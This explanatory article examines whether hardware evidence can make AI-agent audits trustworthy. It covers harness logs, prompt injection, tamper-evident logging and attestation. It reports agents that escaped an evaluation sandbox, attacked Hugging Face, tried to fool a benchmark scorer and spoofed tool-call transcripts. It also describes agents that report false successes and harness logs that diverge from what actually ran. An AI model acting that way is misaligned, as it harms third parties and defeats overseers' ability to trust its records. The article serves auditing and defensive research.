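# Hardware evidence of what AI agents did: can it provide auditing that software cannot?

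## What must an audit of an AI agent establish?

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies run agents that write code, answer customers and pay bills, often with nobody watching each action. An audit of an agent reconstructs afterwards what it did, whether it kept to its rules, and who or what was responsible. The auditor depends on records, and the software that writes them usually belongs to the agent or to its operator, the party that runs the agent and controls the machine or cloud account it runs on. Some researchers, chip makers and standards bodies therefore propose using hardware to keep the records out of the audited party's control. Whether hardware can do this depends on what the records have to show.

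### One step of an agent

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the software that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is kept and when the run may stop. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, adds a requirement that matters for auditing, which is that a harness must include at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. Product names blur the distinction between model and harness, but the glossary of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

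Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. For an agent that pays invoices, one step would run like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools, the history so far and the new invoice.
2. The model returns text, which is either a closing message or a request for a tool call, for instance a payment of a given sum to a given account.
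3. The harness runs the call, using a credential that the bank accepts.
4. The bank moves the money. This is the effect, and it happens outside the harness.
5. The harness adds the bank's reply to the prompt for the next round and writes a log entry.

The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls. The model can run on a different machine from the harness. Codex sends its requests to a network address that the user can configure, so the same harness can run with a different model. The model doesn't always receive the full history. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so an auditor may not be able to read everything the model received at later steps.

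According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code logs each message, tool use and result in a plaintext file in a folder on the user's machine. This makes it convenient to resume work, but it also lets anyone with write access to the folder edit the history.

### A disputed payment

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that reads invoices, compares them with orders and pays through the bank's API. 48,000 euros goes to a new account for a supplier that the company has paid for years. The supplier denies having changed banks and wants its money. The agent's log records an emailed PDF announcing the new account, then an update to the supplier's details, then the payment.

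One possibility is that the log is accurate and the agent followed an instruction planted in the PDF, an attack called prompt injection. The model receives the document's text in the same prompt as the company's instructions and may act on either.

The agent that ran that day may also not have been the one the company had approved. Someone may have switched the harness to a cheaper model, or installed an update that removed the check on new bank accounts. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools are available, how the agent handles context or how the loop ends, while the model stays the same.

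A person may have used the agent's credentials, with no agent involved. Shared API keys, the secret strings that programs present in place of a password, make this easier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. If the agent and three employees share one key, the bank cannot tell from the key which of them acted.

The last explanation is that someone rewrote the log afterwards. An employee might have changed the account by hand and then inserted the entries about the PDF. More than one explanation can also be true, since a person who misused the credentials would have good reason to alter the log.

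### The questions inside attribution

Attribution means establishing which model, software, machine and person were behind a given action. For the payment, this means answering six questions, whose answers depend on which of the competing explanations is true. The table has no column for the rewritten log because it could conceal any of the other explanations.

| Question | Planted instruction | Different model or altered harness | Person using the credentials |
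|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The approved one | Another one, or the approved one in an altered harness | None |
| Which software? | The approved harness | An altered harness, or the approved one with a changed setting | A browser or a script |
| Which machine? | The company's server | Probably the company's server | Possibly any machine |
| Whose authority? | The agent's own mandate, turned to a stranger's purpose | The agent's mandate, given to a different system | Nobody's; the credential was misused |
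| Which action? | A tool call that followed the PDF | A tool call that the approved system might not have made | A payment request with no model output behind it |
| What effect? | 48,000 euros gone | 48,000 euros gone | 48,000 euros gone |

The bank's statement, in the bottom row, is probably the most reliable document in the case, but it is the same under every explanation, so it can't help us choose between them.

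An audit needs more than a model's name to identify the model. The usual description of a model, its model card, is a disclosure by the developer, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can also copy them and run many identical instances at once. The audit must therefore also identify the machine. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware.

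Authority for an agent's action may pass through several people and agents. A finance director may have authorised an agent to pay known suppliers, and that agent may have passed the task to a sub-agent. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, would record in every log entry who originated the request, which agent planned the action, which agent executed it, with what tool, under what authority and against which constraints. Summarising this as "the agent decided" to pay would omit most of these details.

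To establish what the agent did, an audit needs a record of the exact contents of each call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the manufacturer requires a person to approve every new bank account. If the log format has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.

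"Attribution" has other, easily confused meanings in this literature. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) traces an action back to the earlier material it was based on, and the answer depends on what the auditor asks. Asking "Where did this account number come from?" leads to the PDF, while asking "Why did the agent think it could pay a new account?" may lead to a line in the company's own instructions. Both answers matter for the planted-instruction theory.

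*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, to mean finding the operator responsible for an agent that someone has encountered. In the payment case, everyone already knows the operator, and the dispute is about everything else. But the paper's explanation of why the evidence is scattered still applies. The victim sees only the effects. When the operator uses a model over a network, the company hosting it (the model provider) sees the model calls and the account that made them, but not the agent's tools or actions. Only the operator can see both the model calls and what the agent did.

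They illustrate the gap with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its own evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic, and the attack was attributed to OpenAI only when the two investigations were connected.

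### Who might falsify the record

An auditor wants trusted ground truth, meaning a record of what happened that the audited party could not have altered or invented without being noticed. Four parties could make that record unreliable.

An audit should check the agent's account first because the agent is closest to the events. That account can be false even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone. De Macedo describes agents that hit an obstacle and report a success that did not happen, so a final message such as "paid to the usual account" is weak evidence of what happened. An agent with command-line access may also be able to edit the log file, unless permissions prevent it.

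The operator has the most opportunity to tamper with the evidence, since it controls the prompts, the tools, the harness and the machine. It often has a motive too. For example, if the manufacturer's insurer covers outside fraud but not a badly configured agent, the manufacturer benefits from a finding that an outsider planted an instruction. "Operator" here has to include a single dishonest employee and an intruder who has obtained the administrator's password.

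A model provider could serve a different model from the one it advertises, or alter its own call logs. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider and exclude collusion. That assumption is reasonable for tracing scammers, but less so in a dispute where the provider itself might be liable.

The chip maker matters only when the evidence comes from hardware. A manufacturer that builds a signing key into a processor, or vouches for that key, could help produce a false statement that looks genuine, and so could a thief who steals the right secrets. This is far-fetched in a dispute over 48,000 euros, but much less so in one between rival states.

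### Hashes, signatures and chained logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes if the data changes. The Secure Hash Standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires that it be computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash, or to find two different messages with the same hash. An auditor who kept the hash of the PDF on the day it arrived can later check whether a file is the same PDF without having kept a copy.

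To create a digital signature, the signer computes a hash of the message and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact message, but not who signed it or whether the message is true.

Signatures can also become less secure over time. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the US National Security Agency did not specify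 which systems are affected. For an audit record that may reach a court in ten years, it is probably sensible to sign with the newer schemes and keep the option of changing them. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, recommends this flexibility in general, though he heads a cryptography company and has a commercial interest in one of the alternatives.

In a hash-chained log, each new fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry also changes every later fingerprint. A toy rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. In the right-hand column, a forger has changed the last digits of the account number from 52 to 61.

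| Log entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Last digits of the account | 52, changed to 61 | 03 | 12 |
| Amount in thousands of euros | 48 | 57 | 84 |

An auditor who wrote down 57 that evening will notice that the result is now 84. But a forger can easily defeat this toy rule by also changing the amount from 48 to 21, which brings the result back to 57. Real hash functions are designed to make such a compensating change infeasible to find.

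A hash chain does not stop a forger who controls the whole file from recomputing every fingerprint from the altered entry onward. The chain helps only if the latest fingerprint is already stored where the forger cannot change it, or carries a signature the forger cannot produce. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of logs accordingly, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Even a signed chain preserves any false entry the harness wrote. And if the signing key sits on the manufacturer's own server, whoever administers that server can rewrite the log and sign it again.

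### Roots of trust and hardware evidence

So the key must be stored where the administrator cannot access it, and something has to check the software that uses it. That checker could itself be corrupt, and adding another beneath it only moves the problem down a level. The component at the bottom is the root of trust, which everyone must assume works correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary that draws on international standards, says that this component must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) explains why engineers often choose hardware. A protection written in software is only as trustworthy as all the components under it, whereas malware should not be able to tamper with functions built into a chip. The National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025), a glossary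 from the US science academies, says that a root of trust typically includes a small secure part that measures software by taking a hash of it and holds long-term secrets with which the system can attest to its properties.

"Hardware evidence" covers three arrangements built on this idea. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has measured, for example at startup. Isolated execution runs a program in a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine, ideally including its administrator, cannot read or change. Outside observation uses a separate device, perhaps on the network cable, to record what the agent's machine sends and receives. For the disputed payment, attestation can help establish which harness was running, isolation can help establish who could have reached the signing key, and an outside device can help establish whether the company's server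 sent a payment request. If the model runs at the provider, the chip that could identify it is in the provider's data centre, and the manufacturer's own hardware can attest only to the harness.

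## How reliable are the records that agents leave today?

An auditor without hardware evidence has to work from what software recorded. Nian and colleagues set out what such a record must support. A defensible audit ends in a verdict that a particular action took place in a particular context, that it kept or broke a stated rule, and that a particular component or person was responsible, all on evidence that can be trusted. This gives five conditions:

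- **Action recoverability.** The record includes every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage.** It also includes the retries, refusals, approvals and hand-overs around the action. In a thin log, an email that went out at the first attempt looks the same as one that a policy check blocked, the agent reworded and a person then approved.
- **Policy checkability.** The record has the fields needed to decide mechanically whether the agent kept a rule.
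- **Responsibility attribution.** An auditor can follow the chain from the user through each agent and tool to the effect.
- **Evidence integrity.** Nobody could have changed the record unnoticed.

A system can meet any four of these conditions and fail the fifth, and the other four are of little use without integrity. None of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues survey meets all five, and only two make tampering evident or protect the record cryptographically. The paper also leaves open a problem with lifecycle coverage. Even if the log of the disputed payment has a field for approvals, an empty field could mean that nobody approved the new bank account or that nobody recorded the approval.

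### Three tests of logging

Nian and colleagues offer three separate tests, each using a tool of their own, but they did not measure how many working agents meet the conditions.

The first tool scans source code for security flaws. It reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, rating 269 as critical and placing 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever text the model sends without validating it. The paper argues that a system with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the connection is weak, because a tool can log its input exactly without validating it, and a secure tool may log nothing. The findings are therefore mainly evidence about security.

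The second tool, Aegis, sits between the model's request and the tool that would carry it out. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the arguments, the output and the decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak argument against keeping detailed records. The attack results are weaker evidence of how Aegis would perform against an attacker who has studied it. Aegis also records only the immediate executor of a call, not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

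The third test measured what an auditor can recover once the logs are gone. The method slightly shifts the probabilities of each agent's words as the agent writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the right registry can then examine the text and estimate which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. When the researchers stripped out every agent identifier, they reported agent-level attribution of 21.5% to 24.5%, against 0% to 4.2% for the baselines. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result is impressive only if the measure is stricter than a simple choice between agents, as the baselines' low scores suggest. The method only identifies who wrote a text, so it can't establish whether a tool ran or whether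 the agent followed a rule. Nobody in these tests was trying to defeat it.

The paper acknowledges that it has no complete audit of any deployed system and no data on commercial agents, whose internal logging may be better or worse than that of the open-source projects.

### Three places to watch a coding agent

Even a detailed log may not match what the machine did. Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with Claude Code on Windows by recording the same tool calls in three places. A proxy on the network connection captured the model's request for each tool call and the result returned to it. The harness's own telemetry logged the tool's name, its arguments and whether the call succeeded. The operating system recorded each program that started, with its full command line.

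The network traffic and the telemetry both show what the model requested, but only the operating system's record shows what actually happened. That record has no identifier linking a program to a tool call, so Holmwood had to put a unique marker in each command to match the three sources.

In an ordinary run, all three records agreed. But the harness had wrapped the requested command in a longer script for PowerShell, the Windows command language, and neither the network traffic nor the telemetry included the rest of that script. Holmwood then tried to make the records disagree.

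One command contained a placeholder for the computer's name. The network and telemetry records kept the placeholder, while the operating system recorded the real name that PowerShell had substituted. This gap matters little for a computer's name, but an agent told to pay "the account in the supplier file" could leave the same gap, since the log would not show what the file contained at the time.

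In another run, Holmwood asked the agent to save a sentence containing a semicolon and the word "calc". PowerShell treated the semicolon as the end of one command and ran "calc" as the next, which opened the calculator. The logged request contained the text, but no log event recorded a second program. In the same run, the harness started programs 26 other times on its own, including to search for other editors and agents on the machine, and the telemetry recorded none of these starts.

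A record can also include an action that never happened. Holmwood connected a decoy tool that only returned a success message. The model called it and the telemetry marked the call as successful, but the operating system had no record of the command running.

Finally, Holmwood altered the harness in two ways. The model asked for a file called "v1_marker". One change altered the name in the harness's report, and the other altered it in the command the harness ran.

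| Source | Report altered | Command altered |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | v1_marker | v1_marker |
| Harness telemetry | v1_decoy | v1_marker |
| Operating system | v1_marker | v1_decoy |
| File actually written | v1_marker | v1_decoy |

The right-hand column is more worrying because the network and telemetry records agree with each other and are both wrong. Anthropic signs the program file, so someone with access to the machine can check whether it has been altered. A company that only receives the logs remotely can't make that check.

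Holmwood concludes that an auditor needs the operating system's record together with the other records. On its own, the operating system's record is noisy and incomplete. A session with one tool call produced around 900 process events, but they contained nothing about the user's prompt, so an auditor could not tell from them why the agent acted. Holmwood also did not capture file reads. A payment sent over the network by a running program might not start a new process, and this kind of record would then miss it.

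The operating system's records show what happened only if nobody has interfered with them, a limit that matters more in a dispute with an operator, who is usually the system's administrator. Holmwood assumed an attacker with full access to the machine, but tampered only with the harness. Such an attacker could presumably also switch off or alter the Windows event recording. The study covers one harness on one operating system, with prompts written to cause trouble, some of which worked only some of the time. It shows that these gaps exist, but not how common they are.

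### Identifying the agents that attacked Hugging Face

After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the company and OpenAI each had to reconstruct events from records of this kind. The agents had been taking a test based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had more than 17,000 recorded events when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. From these it could reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials that the attacker had touched. It still did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model that someone had manipulated or one that anybody could download.

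The company later published a fuller timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the reconstruction relied on the agents' own logs. Hugging Face retrieved some of these from a third party's code sandbox, which the agents had used as a base, and matched them with logs from its own platform. The agents had administrator rights on that sandbox, so they could probably have altered or deleted what they left there. Matching the logs makes the reconstruction more credible, because a forger would have had to keep two companies' records consistent. But the timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and it deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material.

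Identifying the sandbox did not settle whose security had failed. The sandbox ran on the platform of Modal, a cloud company. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face revised its account to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. One of Modal's customers had left a service open to the public.

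OpenAI had the records that Hugging Face lacked, including the agents' transcripts, but did not connect them with the attack. OpenAI gives the sequence in its technical report. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led its staff to the ExploitGym agents, but they saw no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

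Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) draws on a talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and dates OpenAI's realisation to this exchange.

The attribution therefore rested on two revoked credentials, an account, and a server name, none of which had been created to identify an agent. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but the match came when it did because OpenAI found the credentials and got in touch, which an operator with something to hide could have chosen not to do.

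OpenAI had also seen part of the behaviour earlier. On 27 June a monitoring alert led its responders to agents using an internal server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The problem at that point was how people interpreted the evidence, and better logging would not necessarily have changed that.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.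 They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had withdrawn.

The Hugging Face timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They attribute roughly 95% of the agents in the attack to the research prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards, though they can't exclude a small contribution from other models.

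The records also cast doubt on the first account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) said the same in its first statement on 21 July. The transcripts and messages suggest that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, which would make a search for proper solutions pointless. OpenAI's later technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to obtain solutions. Hugging Face's platform logs probably could not settle the disagreement, since an agent with either motive might download the same files.

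The reliability of these findings depends on how complete the data were. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then looked for the action that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, partly because the agents' containers had reset, so the investigators put their coverage of activity on the board at a bit over 90%. Comparing two datasets like this is a useful check, although both came from OpenAI.

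The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They saw only one transcript for the period before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but they can't rule it out.

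OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases others. It also withheld some quantities and details of how it had trained and used the prototype. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers outside the company cannot verify this, though the investigators accepted no payment from OpenAI except free use of its models for the analysis.

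The agents also tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they developed a way to make a tool call appear as one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the result in the transcript is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but their automated search missed some known tampering, and a more careful forgery would be harder to find.

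OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to contradict the investigators, who found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two may be referring to different logs. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a log after it was written, and Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either. An unedited transcript can still contain a false result if the agent falsified the result before the logging software received it.

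Wijk and colleagues had more material than anyone could read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents produced well over a thousand pages. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. This casts more doubt on findings that depend on judging an agent's intent than on the basic sequence of events, much of which Hugging Face's records support.

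### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Paying a company's invoices is not listed as high-risk, so the requirement would probably not cover the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a system's release, probably including internal evaluations like OpenAI's.

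The duty was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the company that uses it must keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. The supplier must also give the authorities access to its logs when they make a reasoned request.

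None of these provisions requires logs to be protected from the operator. They do not mention signatures, hash chains or storage that the operator can't alter. The Act's cybersecurity requirements concern attacks by unauthorised third parties, which do not include an operator editing its own log. Technical standards may require more, but under the Act's wording an operator could probably meet the logging duty with files that its own administrator can rewrite.

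Some financial rules are stricter. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, brokers that keep required records electronically must either use storage that prevents the records from being rewritten or erased, or preserve a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion.

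## Is it true that software cannot audit software?

The law lets many operators keep logs that their own administrators can rewrite. Some advocates of hardware evidence see this as a flaw in software logging as such. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software writes the log of what the agent did.
2. Whoever controls the layer beneath a piece of software, such as the operating system or the machine itself, controls what that software does and writes.
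3. The operator controls the layer beneath the logging software.
4. Therefore the log cannot count as evidence against the operator.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, makes the argument with the example of an operator that has told a regulator which model version it runs. If somebody swaps the model, the log can still be well formed and correctly signed. In Sokolov's phrase, "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov goes further and concludes that the missing evidence has to come from hardware that the operator can't rewrite.

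*Technology Innovation Institute* (Aaraj, 2026), a commentary for the magazine *Fortune*, discusses a finance agent that can update supplier records and route payments, much like the manufacturer's purchasing agent. Aaraj says such agents' logs are often incomplete and hard to validate, and recommends adding hardware attestation and tamper-resistant records. Aaraj heads the research institute named in the title and specialises in cryptography and trusted platforms, so the remedy comes from Aaraj's own field. Companies that sell chips with attestation features, or rent out machines that contain them, have a more obvious commercial interest.

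Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong, because a log can be evidence against the operator who controls it. Suppose the manufacturer's log shows that an administrator switched off the check on new bank accounts. That entry is believable because the manufacturer could have removed it and didn't. A log with no incriminating entries would be worthless as a defence, since the manufacturer could have deleted them.

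### Source code and the program that runs

An operator might respond by opening its software to inspection. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why reading the source code isn't enough. Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, attacked the compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. The attack had three stages:

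1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password that Thompson knew.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added another change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both changes.
3. After compiling the altered source once and installing the result as the official compiler, Thompson could delete both changes from the source.

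From then on, clean source code produced a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program. The attack works because a compiled compiler can contain information that no longer appears in its source. Thompson gives a harmless example, the code number for the vertical tab character. A programmer has to write the number, 11, into the compiler's source only once. Later versions of the source can refer to the character by name, because each compiled version passes the number on to the next.

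The manufacturer could give the auditor source code that checks new bank accounts, even if the program that handled the disputed payment had no such check. A dishonest operator wouldn't need an attack as elaborate as Thompson's, because it could run a different program from the one it showed the auditor.

The lecture also gives a reason to distrust hardware, though, because Thompson extended the warning to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, where a well-installed bug would be "almost impossible to detect". David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation also describes a software remedy, diverse double-compiling, in which an auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. The auditor uses the result to compile the same source again, then compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If compilation is repeatable and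 the two match, the suspect compiler does only what its source describes, unless the second compiler contains the same hidden changes.

### A new key for every entry

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker may take over the machine that keeps a log, and have tried to limit the damage. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed protecting each entry with a different key. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry it hashes the current key to get the next one, and destroys the old one:

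k(i+1) = H(k(i))

Here k(i) is the key for entry number i, and H is a hash function. The logging machine uses k(i) to compute a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The tag covers a hash chain of all the entries so far. The trusted machine has the starting key, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

In a toy version, the starting key is 37, and each later key is the last two digits of the previous key's square. An intruder takes over the manufacturer's server after the second entry.

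| Log entry | Key | What the intruder has |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice arrives | 37 | Nothing, because the server has destroyed the key |
| Supplier's bank details change | 69 | Nothing, because the server has destroyed the key |
| Payment | 61 | The key itself |
| Bank's reply | 21 | The means to compute the key |

The intruder can easily compute the key that follows 61, since 61 squared is 3,721 and the last two digits give 21. But they can't tell which key the server used before 61, because 19, 31, 69 and 81 all lead to it. They could quickly try all four, but a real hash function makes it infeasible to find even one candidate.

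The intruder therefore can't alter the first two entries unnoticed. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next sees the log. The intruder can write anything from the third entry onwards and tag it correctly. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect entries written after an intruder has gained control.

This is a serious limit if the operator is dishonest. A manufacturer that intended to cheat from the beginning would have no honest period for the scheme to protect. It could keep a copy of the starting key instead of destroying it, and later compute valid tags for a rewritten log, as long as the trusted machine had not yet received the original. The scheme therefore protects the supplier from a dishonest manufacturer less well than it protects the manufacturer from a later intruder.

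The supplier also can't check the tags independently. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that logs secured with shared keys can't be publicly verified and depend on a trusted server. Anyone who has the key to check a tag can also forge one. If the manufacturer's security department runs that server, the supplier has little reason to trust the result.

### Rewritten logs and false entries

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the keeper of the log is ever honest. In their design, clients submit events to an untrusted logger, and auditors check its work. After each event, the logger publishes a signed commitment, a hash that covers the entire log up to that point.

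The logger computes this hash as a tree. It hashes each event, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash remains at the top. To prove that an event is in the log, the logger supplies only the other hashes needed to recompute the top hash from that event. A log of 80 million events has about 27 levels, and such a proof took 3 KB, while a simple hash chain might need 800 MB. A similar proof shows that today's commitment extends last week's without changing anything in it. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, which is more than enough for an agent that makes a few hundred tool calls in a run.

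The design exposes a rewritten log only if people check for it. Clients must pass each commitment to the auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. The auditors must also compare the commitments they receive, because a dishonest logger could show different histories to different people.

The log, like a signed hash chain, preserves an entry whether or not it is true. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client "could insert garbage".

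A false entry has to be logged before the auditors receive that day's commitments. Suppose an employee changes the supplier's account by hand on Monday and decides on Thursday to blame a PDF. The auditors already hold Monday's commitments, so if the employee adds an email to Monday's log, the log will no longer match them. An employee who planned the fraud in advance could log a fake email first and escape detection. Tamper-evident logs are therefore better at catching cover-ups than prepared frauds.

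### Timing a machine's answers

A secure log can't show which software wrote it. Software-based attestation tries to establish this remotely, without a special chip, by measuring how quickly a machine responds. SWATT, an early scheme, did this for small embedded devices. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) applied the idea to an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor.

The checking computer sends the untrusted machine a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents it from preparing its answer in advance. A small function on the untrusted machine then uses the nonce to compute a checksum of its own code, and returns the result. The checking computer has both the correct answer and the time that processor should take to produce it. Malware could keep a clean copy of the function elsewhere in memory and compute the checksum over that, but the extra instructions should cause a detectable delay.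 If the answer is correct and on time, the function then hashes the program the auditor wants to check, and starts it.

Seshadri and colleagues built a detector on top of Pioneer for rootkits, malware that hides itself by altering the operating system. It detected every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they used. But the method depends on several assumptions:

- The checker knows the exact processor model, its clock speed and its memory delays.
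- The machine can't ask a faster computer to work out the answer for it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting it directly to the checker with a cable.
- The attacker may control all the software but leaves the hardware alone, so nobody has fitted a faster processor.
- No faster way of computing the checksum exists, because an attacker could use the time saved to cheat. Proving this was an open problem.

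An operator under audit can break most of these assumptions. It owns the machine, or chooses which cloud machine to rent, and usually has other computers that could help. Over the internet, ordinary variation in network delay would also hide the small slowdown the method is meant to detect.

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) also attacked such schemes in practice, using commercially available sensors, and some of their attacks targeted SWATT specifically. One of their general attacks builds a rootkit out of fragments of legitimate code. Another compresses code to make room for malicious code. Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Security Framework for Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* that these schemes can't use stored secrets or trusted hardware, so the usual cryptographic arguments don't apply. They also found that earlier work was vague about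 its goals and assumptions, which limits confidence in its security claims. The case against software-based attestation is strong when an operator has physical access to its own machines.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no tool can correctly determine, for every possible harness, whether it will ever pay a new account without approval.

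The theorem allows for tools that work on many programs but sometimes fail to reach an answer. It applies to any procedure, whatever machine runs it, so a checker built into a chip has the same limit as one written in software.

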